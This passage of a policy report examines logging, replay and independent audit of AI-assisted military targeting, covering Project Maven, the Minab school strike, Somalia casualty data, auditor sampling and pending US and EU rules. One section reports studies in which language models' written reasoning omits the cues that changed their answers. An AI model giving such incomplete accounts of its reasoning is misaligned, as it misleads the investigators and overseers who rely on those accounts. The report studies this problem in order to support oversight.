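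Logging also adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder typically added 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, so a recommendation with 1,000 logged events would take about a twentieth of a second longer. Waiting for an outside party to confirm each entry could take much longer, or block a decision if the connection failed, so the software should write entries locally and send their hashes to the outside party afterwards.

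Secrecy is a more serious concern, because a complete targeting log would reveal sources, methods and weaknesses. Some designs let an auditor check a log without reading it. In PALA-1, a format by Sparysh and Verteletskyi for robots and devices without a network connection, the hash chain covers a short header for each entry, while the contents can remain encrypted, so an auditor without security clearance can confirm that the chain is unbroken. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an operator can disclose some events without revealing the rest. But the operator chooses which events to disclose, and an inquiry into civilian deaths would need the power to choose for itself.

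An enemy may also capture a device with its log. PALA-1 lets an operator destroy the key to an entry. Nobody can then read the contents, but the chain still passes its checks. If the device held the only key, destroying that key would protect the secret but lose the evidence. The operator should therefore keep a copy of the key at headquarters and upload the log whenever a connection is available. A device that is still encrypting new entries must also hold the current key, so an enemy who seizes it while it is running might read the most recent entries. Devices at the front should carry as little history as possible.

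Privacy matters most in civilian systems, where logs may contain the income, illnesses and addresses of millions of people. Keeping only hashes gives less protection than it seems to, because anyone can hash the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and find the one that matches a hashed date of birth. Keeping encrypted originals in a separate store, and recording everyone who opens them, protects people better and still allows replay. Reviewers have privacy interests too. If managers use the recorded times to rank them by speed, reviewers will have a reason to hurry and their reviews will get worse.

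### A model's written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can leave out what drove the answer, so it may mislead an investigator who treats it as an explanation of the decision. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user favoured one option. The models often switched to the suggested answer and justified it with plausible arguments that did not mention the cue.

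Models trained to reason at length don't always mention what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave such models hints and examined the cases in which a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and current ones may have different rates, but an investigator can't assume that a model's written reasoning is complete.

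Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their recorder. They argue that its form varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and property issues, and that suppliers may forbid customers to log it. But leaving it out can lose useful evidence. If the reviewer saw the reasoning, it should be logged with the rest of what was on the screen, because it may have persuaded them. It can also suggest which inputs to test.

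An investigator can then use replay to check the model's written reasoning. Suppose the model classified the warehouse as a depot and cited the lorries at the loading bays as the reason. The investigator removes the lorries from the image, and the model still outputs "depot". With the lorries restored and the database label removed, it outputs "commercial warehouse". The label determined the classification, although the written reasoning never mentioned it.

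## Who should investigate civilian harm, and with what access

Even a complete log is of little use if only the unit that fired the missile can open it. The usual first inquiry into a wrongful strike is a civilian harm assessment, in which a military examines whether one of its own operations killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. The argument for giving this work to independent auditors has four steps:

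1. Operators do not usually notice silent failures by themselves.
2. Investigators can find the cause only from records made at the time.
3. The operator controls those records and has an interest in what investigators conclude.
4. Investigators therefore need records that the operator fixed in advance and cannot change, and they must not answer to the operator.

The argument for giving independent investigators access to internal military records is weaker if militaries reliably find their own errors, if investigators don't need those records, or if auditors come to depend on the people they audit.

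### Whether militaries notice their own errors

For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes by the US-led coalition against Islamic State in northern Iraq. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, while the coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in about one in 157. Khan and Gopal worked in a few areas around Mosul, so their rate may not hold for the whole campaign, but the choice of areas is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap.

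Part of the gap comes from how the US military assesses reports of harm. Staff first search the strike log for an attack that matches the reported place and time, and they can close the case if they find none. In a 2022 study ordered by Congress, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found that these logs could be incomplete. If the log omits a strike or gives the wrong coordinates, staff can reject a true report before anyone looks at other evidence.

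Staff then look for civilians in the aircraft's video. In 2021 The New York Times published Khan's analysis of more than 1,300 assessments obtained from the Pentagon. Staff often dismissed reports because the footage showed no bodies in the rubble. But the footage was often too short to settle the matter, and an overhead camera cannot show people inside a building. In other cases there was no footage because equipment had failed or the unit had not kept the recording, and staff treated the lack of footage as a reason to reject the report.

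These losses compound. Suppose the log omits one strike in five, and the video shows civilian deaths in half of the remaining cases where they occurred. The military would then confirm only 40 of 100 true reports, even if all its staff were honest and careful.

The investigating officer usually comes from the same chain of command as the unit that attacked. *In Search of Answers* (2020), by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, examined 228 US military investigations from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. Investigators visited the site in only 16 per cent of them. War can make a visit too dangerous, but without one the file consists mainly of the unit's own records and its members' statements.

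Two US strikes in Somalia show how this works in practice. In April 2018, US Africa Command announced that an attack near the town of El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. The Intercept (2019) reported that a year later the command admitted a woman and a child were among the dead, its first confirmed case of civilian deaths in Somalia. The Guardian (2026) found that a US strike on the town of Jamaame had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. Six months later, the US had apparently opened no investigation and had not admitted any civilian deaths.

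The Pentagon has also reduced its ability to learn from past cases. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which lost most of its staff in 2025, scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Officials told Turse that the remaining nine people may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. An AI assistant could help so few people search logs and witness reports. But if it draws on the same target database as the planners, it will classify a mislabelled school as a naval building and may recommend closing the case.

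Militaries find some of their own errors. Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship after rechecking the evidence. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) describes an official review in which the Defense Department accepted responsibility for two attacks in Yemen in 2025. Military staff also have knowledge that outsiders lack. For example, they may have intercepted calls showing that a man his neighbours describe as a shopkeeper commanded a rocket unit. An investigator without access to those calls would count him as a civilian.

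The Yemen review is weaker evidence for self-correction than it seems, because Congress required it and Airwars had already documented the campaign strike by strike. An investigating team does need targeting officers, since without them it would misread much of what it found, but they can come from a command that had no part in the strike.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at a US base in Jordan. One missile hit a parked car in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border. The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) recounts that Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, had stepped out of his home after hearing noise overhead. The explosion killed him as he stood beside the car. His brother said the family needed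 two days to gather his remains.

The US military's admissions were vague. According to Airwars' record of the strike, the military accepted two civilian deaths in a December 2024 quarterly report but did not make clear whether they had occurred in Iraq or in a separate incident in Syria. A month later, the Defense Department sent al-Rawi's elder brother a condolence letter, signed by the Air Force chief of staff, that included nothing about the circumstances. In a review published in summer 2025, the department accepted one civilian casualty. The family says it received no compensation from the US military. Most sources told Airwars that al-Rawi did not belong to any armed group, though one listed him among a brigade's "martyrs".

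Whether AI helped select the target is still unclear, as Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) explains. Soon after the attacks, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven had helped to identify the targets. Two years later, Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error in this strike. A spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described.

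The first reply may mean that investigators ruled AI out, which would contradict the second reply. It may instead mean that they found no mention of AI in files that never record its use. That reading is plausible, because Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments and none examined the technology behind the choice of target. The two replies would then be compatible, but the first would be no evidence that the military did not use AI.

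Moore's remark about 85 targets does not settle the matter either, because it does not show that software found this particular car. Even if Maven did find the car, that would not show that Maven had failed. The car may have belonged to a militia, and the mistake may have been overlooking a man standing next to it. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the detection data for this strike, the image the officers saw and their estimate of who was nearby.

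Marking the use of AI is not difficult. By 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency was using AI so routinely that it had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If strike files had carried the same notice, the spokesperson could have answered the question in minutes.

Outsiders can use public evidence to show that a strike was wrong, but they can seldom tell from it which check to repair. In the Minab case, they established from public sources what the building was and whose weapon hit the compound. They could not learn from these sources why several reviews had left the label unchanged, and they know of the 2019 note only through officials.

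### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

When militaries do not disclose which strikes used AI, researchers can only compare the periods before and after its introduction. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis by The Intercept and Airwars, makes this comparison for Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. The table gives Airwars' figures for the two years on either side of that date, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Deaths per strike are calculated from the other figures.

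| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths. Maven could still have contributed to the increase, since one of its purposes is to find more targets in less time. A system that doubles the number of strikes will roughly double civilian deaths even if each strike is as accurate as before.

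The rise in harm per strike is less certain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in four. Death counts are even less stable, because a single strike on a crowded building can add a dozen deaths.

Other changes happened at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened earlier rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes, the harm per strike or both.

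Shabibi therefore concludes only that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates maintain it did, and does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. That conclusion is justified, but the looser rules would have hidden any modest improvement in the data. Palantir responded to the investigation by calling Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but offered no figures of its own.

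Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) reports that the first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 per cent. The models may have been more accurate in Somalia, because engineers first trained them on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

A list of the strikes that used Maven would allow a much better test. Researchers could compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, although they would still have to account for any commanders who used it on harder targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven supported is classified.

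Maven's part in an attack can take years to emerge. During the 2019 raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, human observers missed a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha, but Maven detected it. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, a farm worker named Barakat. Barakat said they had been driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

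Manson revealed Maven's role only this year. On this account, the software correctly identified a vehicle, and the dispute is over the judgement that its passengers were a threat. Investigators would need the 2019 records to establish who made that judgement and on what grounds.

### The Pentagon's Minab inquiry

The inquiry into the Minab strike is the clearest recent example of an operator controlling both the records and the findings. Within a week of the strike on 28 February 2026, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which establish whether a weapon hit its intended target and what it damaged. By 5 March, Reuters had reported that an initial internal inquiry found US forces likely responsible.

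In March the Pentagon gave the main investigation of the Iran school strike to a general from outside Central Command, the headquarters that had run the strike. Investigators interviewed service members who had taken part, and the findings went to Central Command in April. These details come from CNN, as relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An official attributed the delay that followed to the need to examine layers of mistakes going back years.

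Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base. Satellite images show that a barrier had separated the school from the naval compound for about a decade. Cooper, whose command was under investigation, was publicly describing the site much as the outdated label did.

In June the inquiry was reportedly in its final stages. On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, demanded the findings within a week. They also asked for an unclassified account and a plan to prevent a repeat (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing.

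Three days later CNN reported that, as of early July, nobody had ordered the standard third stage of the damage assessment. In that stage analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all available intelligence about a strike. One official said Central Command had "locked down" the investigation, and sources said only a few officers could see what the interviews had revealed. Commanders still ordering strikes on Iran might have used that information to avoid a similar mistake.

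CNN's sources gave two explanations for the missing review. One said it could not run alongside the outside general's investigation. That would explain a delay until the findings arrived in April, but not obviously the months afterwards. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claim that they had been "obliterated". The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his post. Moving an inquiry from one part of the military to another will not make it independent if analysts expect an unwelcome finding to end careers.

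The command also had a direct interest in the question of whether senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence. An earlier CNN report, which the Jerusalem Post article summarises, alleged that they had done so for the sake of "expediency". The DIA could be to blame for a stale label, but ignoring such a warning would be the command's own decision. The claim rests on anonymous officials, and the command they accuse holds the internal records that could confirm or refute it.

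In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' summary of the Bloomberg story, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By late November, seven months after the findings reached Central Command, the Pentagon had still not published them.

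An investigation of this kind can move faster. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, an Air Force general from outside the responsible command presented the main findings about ten weeks after the attack, though the Pentagon kept the full report classified. The Kabul strike was simpler to investigate because surveillance aircraft had filmed the car for hours and all the relevant decisions took place within one day. This may justify some extra months for the Minab investigation, but it does not explain withholding a finished report until after an election.

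### The UN mission's findings

On 27 March, the UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate on the strike. Its fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in its attacks on the school and on a sports centre in the city of Lamerd. The mission also called the school "clearly identifiable" and judged that leaving the target data uncorrected "went beyond mere negligence", according to Crust News. The State Department disputed the report's credibility.

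Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) describes how the mission concluded in the same report that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity against its own people, which makes the charge of bias against the mission harder to sustain. But some of its findings about Minab are more secure than others. Anyone can check from satellite images whether the school was identifiable. Whether the failure went beyond negligence depends on what particular officers knew, and the best evidence of that is in interviews and messages that the Pentagon holds. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission had no power to demand US records, but its conclusion is still the fullest official account of responsibility because the Pentagon has kept its own report closed.

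### Secrecy as an objection

A military has good reasons to keep strike files from the public. A full file on the Minab strike could reveal which Iranian communications the US intercepts, how often US satellites pass over Iran and how US analysts can be deceived. Iran could use this information while the war continues.

Secrecy limits who may read the file, but someone other than the responsible command can choose the readers. Congressional committees and government auditors employ staff with security clearances, and the senators asked for an unclassified account rather than the raw intelligence. If it is true that the entry had not been checked since 2013, saying so would reveal nothing to Iran about US satellites.

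Officials can also classify information to prevent embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell from a closed file whether that was the reason. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon and Central Command were withholding from other branches of the US military even basic planning details that had previously been shared. An independent reviewer with a security clearance could check whether each piece of information needs to be secret and publish whatever does not. The Pentagon would have to accept that the reviewer might overrule it, which it has not done for Minab.

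### Types of investigator

No existing investigator combines full independence, full access and the power to change anything. The table compares the main types of investigator as they operate in the cases above and under US law.

| Investigator | Independence | Access | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The responsible command | None | Full and immediate | Can change procedures the same day |
| A general from another command | Partial, since the military appoints the general and receives the findings | Full, if superiors agree | Recommends only |
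| Inspector general | Moderate, inside the department but with legal protection | Broad, though the defense secretary can block some inquiries | Recommends, and reports to Congress |
| The legislature's auditor | High | Broad by law, weaker for intelligence | Publishes, and cannot give orders |
| Court | High | Can compel evidence, unless secrecy rules prevent it | Can order payment or stop a practice |
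| International body | High towards the state under investigation | Public evidence and witnesses, records only if the state agrees | Publishes findings |

The Minab inquiry shows that who receives a report and may publish it matters at least as much as who writes it. The general appointed to investigate came from outside Central Command, so the inquiry was independent while it was under way. That independence ended in April, when the command received the findings and could decide what to do with them.

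An inspector general has a permanent staff and does not need a new appointment after each strike. But US law lets the defense secretary stop an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence, provided that Congress learns of the decision, and most targeting errors involve both. The inspector general's legal protection is also weaker than it looks, since President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

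The Government Accountability Office (GAO) answers to Congress and can choose to examine a whole system before anybody has died. Its British counterpart, the National Audit Office, had outcomes for nearly every suspended claim in the child-benefit case, so it could work out how many families an earlier payroll check would have spared. The GAO can sue a federal agency for most records, but not for those the president designates as related to foreign intelligence, which could cover much of a target database.

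Courts have the strongest powers and ended both Robodebt and the Michigan fraud findings, but they rarely use them in US military cases. In 1998 US missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, which the US government had linked to chemical weapons. The owners denied the link and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the government had been right, because it held that judges may not review such a decision by the president.

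The Australian royal commission on Robodebt is the best model among the cases covered so far for investigating a single grave incident. It was independent of the department it investigated, could summon ministers and demand documents, and published its report. A legislature's auditor is better for routine checks because it already has staff and can return every year. Both would need experts with security clearance to investigate military targeting.

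Any outside auditor will still need the operator's staff to explain the database, and perhaps the supplier's engineers to interpret Maven's logs. Over several years, auditors may come to share the outlook of the people they work with, or hope to be hired by them. An auditor that has lost its independence can do more harm than having no auditor, because its approval reassures the public.

These risks are reasons to limit what the operator controls. The legislature should pay for the audit, and the auditor should choose the cases and publish without asking for permission. The operator should deposit the hashes of its logs with an outside party every day, before anyone knows which strikes will be disputed. An auditor who relies on military staff to explain a log can then at least be sure that nobody rewrote it after the strike. The legislature could also test the auditors by having a second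 team recheck a few of their cases without seeing the first result.

### How many cases an auditor must check

An auditor who investigates only reported deaths will miss the strikes that nobody reports, so the auditor should also investigate a random sample of strikes. Random sampling detects common errors more reliably than rare ones. If a share p of all targets is wrong and the auditor checks n of them at random, the chance of finding no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 per cent and n is 100, that chance is 37 per cent, so a sample without errors would be weak evidence that there are none.

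To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below some limit, the auditor needs enough clean cases that a rate at the limit would produce such a result only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran in 38 days.

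| Cases checked, with no error found | Highest error rate that remains plausible | Wrong targets this would allow among 13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 130 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 13 |

Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no errors. If the auditor finds one error among them, the sample can rule out only error rates above about one in 630. The several hundred cases that Israeli intelligence staff reportedly checked for Lavender were enough to detect an error rate of about 10 per cent, but would have been far too few to show that a more accurate system was safe.

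The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error in the sample. If the auditor catches only half of them, the required number of cases doubles to about 6,000. If the auditor relies on the planners' own database, finding no errors is not evidence that the labels are current, however large the sample, so each case needs evidence from outside that database.

Auditing 3,000 cases at five hours each would take 15,000 hours, or about nine people working for a year. The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre had 40 staff before the cuts. Auditors can do most of the work from saved records after the strikes, without delaying any operation. Commanders may object that they cannot spare people in wartime, but that objection is stronger against full inquiries, where interviews take officers away from their posts. It therefore makes sense to reserve full inquiries for reported deaths and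 for errors that the sample reveals.

Auditors can find errors sooner by concentrating on the entries most likely to be wrong. Suppose one target in 1,000 is wrong, and 90 per cent of the errors are in the tenth of the database that nobody has checked for more than five years. The error rate among those entries is then nine in 1,000, and a random sample of about 330 of them has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one error. That sample would not measure errors elsewhere, so the auditor should also draw a smaller sample from the rest of the database.

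## Current rules and proposals for logging and audit

An outside auditor can check thousands of strikes only if a rule requires the military to keep the records and hand them over. No US law specifically requires this for decision-support systems. Federal records law gives agencies a general duty to document their decisions, but it does not require them to keep the model version, the intermediate scores or the screen a reviewer saw. More specific rules exist for weapons, attacks and civilian software.

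### Directive 3000.09 and the model-assessment team

Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, is the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development or fielding. The quoted phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

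The directive covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected. In a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it leaves out software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive can therefore cover a homing missile but not the program that proposed its target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this gap to the assumption that decision-support systems preserve human judgement because a person gives the final order.

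Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act created a team to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses. The Institute for Law & AI lists the resulting framework among the act's notable AI provisions. The team has until June 2027 to write a standard method of assessment. Its work could cover decision-support systems, because it applies to AI models and not only to weapons. But assessing a model in advance does not record what it did in a particular case, and a model that passes every test can still repeat a false label from a database.

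### Duties to verify targets and investigate harm

The laws of war apply whatever software a military uses. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but customary law contains similar duties. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a commander with a decade-old file on a fixed building has to do more than one with ten minutes to hit a moving launcher. The protocol doesn't require anyone to record how they verified a target, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they verified it.

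Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether this includes decision-support systems. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that states should review such systems as rigorously as weapons. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, argue that Lavender and the Gospel could formally pass a review, because the problem lies more in how the Israeli army used them. They also note that operators switched Maven from video analysis to targeting, so approval of the original use would not cover the new one. They want repeated reviews, with auditability at every stage from target development to the assessment after a strike.

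The duty to investigate is narrower than the duty to verify. States must investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces, but most war crimes require intent or at least recklessness, and an officer who believed a false label may have shown neither. Some lawyers think states must examine every possible violation of the laws of war, but states have no settled duty to trace the cause of every mistaken strike. A strike caused by a silent failure is unusually likely to fall outside any settled duty to investigate, because everyone involved may have acted in good faith.

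Crootof argues that neither international nor US law gives civilians a remedy for accidental harm, and that military contractors are protected from product liability. She proposes mechanisms to compensate victims, which would also give institutions a reason to prevent accidents. A military that had to pay for each mistake would have a stronger motive to find out what caused it, although compensation would not require a log.

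### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes more concrete logging duties, though they do not apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. These systems must record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that suppliers and users can spot risks and monitor how they work. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can demand access. Suppliers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

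Amendments agreed this year postponed these duties. For listed uses such as benefit decisions, they will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

The act mostly leaves open which events a system must log. For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, the log must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. A similar list for benefit decisions would have helped the families whose payments HMRC stopped. The act excludes programs that only execute rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt. It would apply to a Dutch-style risk model that learns from data, but six months of logs would cover only a small part of an error that lasts for years.

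The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. Poland has bought Maven, but the act will not require its army to log what Maven recommends. If a supplier sold the same software to a police force, the civilian use could fall under the act.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress sets much of US military policy through an annual defence authorisation bill. The House committee approved its version by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June 2026, MeriTalk reports. By mid-October the full House had passed a version, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

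A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and appears to be the compromise between the chambers. It was still a bill then, so none of the provisions below were in force. They may also have changed since the spring, as did an unrelated section on research budgets, where the word "certification" in May had become "guidance" by December.

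The most relevant House provision is section 1513, in the May text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It would give the defense secretary a year to extend Pentagon policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. The text lists operational planning, target development, the matching of weapons to targets, and engagement recommendations. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calls this a "big change."

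The new policy would have to group systems by factors such as their autonomy and the consequences of their use, then set rules for approval, testing, training, human override and periodic review. For records, section 1513 would mandate only "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability". The secretary could satisfy this with a full log that allows replay or with a list of approval times. Until the end of 2032, Congress would receive twice-yearly reports that include the systems the department had approved, restricted or suspended. Current operations would not have to stop in the meantime.

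Section 1501 would create a department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents. Reportable incidents would include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, a serious loss of performance, and near misses, where behaviour could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The programme would need a way to share logs, system data and model information with the people analysing an incident. It would also protect soldiers, civilian staff and contractors who report a problem in good faith.

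A Pentagon official would decide whether each incident needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For department-wide incidents, someone would have to confirm that the fixes were in place "before continued operational use". This comes close to a suspension rule, but the department itself would decide when it applies.

Section 1512 of the same bill aims to speed up adoption by putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It also requires a registry of version histories, which would help an investigator identify the version behind a disputed recommendation.

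The Senate committee's text, finished on 10 June, is more specific about records. According to the Arms Control Association, the systems it covers would have to record target-selection data and logic, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and allow people to intervene or shut them down. The text would also set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes much of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping lethal force under human authority.

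The Senate text would put the Pentagon's operational testing office in charge of checking that systems work in realistic conditions. This year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) found in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that the proposals in Congress still left important gaps in protection for civilians. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for strong safeguards in the final act.

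### Proposals from researchers, the Red Cross and states

In a memo with no legal force, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon add AI decision support to Directive 3000.09. One named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated targets or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. Lawyers would review the systems as means or methods of warfare, and the military would preserve logs and the models' written reasoning. The logged inputs matter more because the written reasoning can be incomplete.

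In Foreign Policy In Focus, the journalist Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule". If credible evidence of grave civilian harm emerged, the military would temporarily stop using the AI system involved for comparable missions. Independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the public would receive an explanation of the system's role. Hudson compares this to the software engineering practice of halting new releases once a service exceeds its permitted number of failures. Hudson considers section 1513 a start but notes that it contains no automatic pause. Neither of the 2027 committee bills appears to include such a rule, based on their published summaries.

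Hudson also reports that the Red Cross advises states to conduct after-action reviews and to have their militaries retest or suspend AI systems when concerns arise about reliability, safety or legal compliance. These recommendations have a broader trigger than Hudson's own rule, because a concern about reliability can arise before anyone dies.

In *Questions for Congress*, published by Just Security on 2 November 2026, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) list questions for lawmakers to ask Defense Department officials. The questions cover how the department uses AI to select targets and what protects civilians from harm. Congress can hold hearings and demand documents without passing a law, though the questions themselves would not create a new duty. In the Minab case, lawmakers could ask whether anyone vetted the target and what staff had been told Maven would flag.

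States' negotiations have focused on autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for decision support. States could add it to the existing talks, start a separate process, or give it no special treatment. Adding it would draw on years of work about human control, but could complicate talks that are already difficult. A separate process could examine how people over-rely on recommendations, but would require another negotiation. Blanchard and Bruun do not choose an option, but advise states to consider whether they need a separate process. Human Rights Watch's *addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) also looks beyond autonomous weapons, drawing on the organization's research into Israel's digital tools in Gaza.

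Existing international texts on military AI are voluntary. A US-led political declaration of 2023 explicitly includes decision support. It calls for data sources and documentation that a state's own defence personnel can audit, and for the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles for military AI, and the United States and China were not among them.

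| Proposal | Systems covered | Trigger | Records required | Who gets access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, section 1513 | Weapons and AI that influences decisions on force | Approval and periodic review | Left to the defense secretary | Pentagon, with reports to Congress | Approval, restriction or suspension |
| House bill, section 1501 | All Pentagon AI | Harm, near misses and serious malfunctions | Relevant logs, system data and model information | Pentagon analysts, with yearly reports to Congress | Fixes before further use in the gravest cases |
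| Senate committee text | Autonomous weapons and military AI | Use of the system, failures and near misses | Target-selection data and logic | Operators and the Pentagon | Human intervention or shutdown |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | AI that generates targets or recommends lethal force | Each engagement | Logs and written reasoning | Not specified | A named person is accountable |
| Hudson's stop rule | AI-assisted targeting | Credible evidence of grave civilian harm | Data and approval process open to review | Independent reviewers, with a public explanation | Temporary suspension |
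| Red Cross | Military AI | Operations and concerns about a system | After-action review | Mainly the military | Retesting or suspension |
| Hathaway and colleagues | AI in targeting | Questions from lawmakers | Answers from officials | Congress | Political pressure |
| 2023 declaration | Military AI, including decision support | Development and unintended behaviour | Auditable data sources and documentation | The state's own defence personnel | Deactivation if needed |

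### What the proposals would have changed

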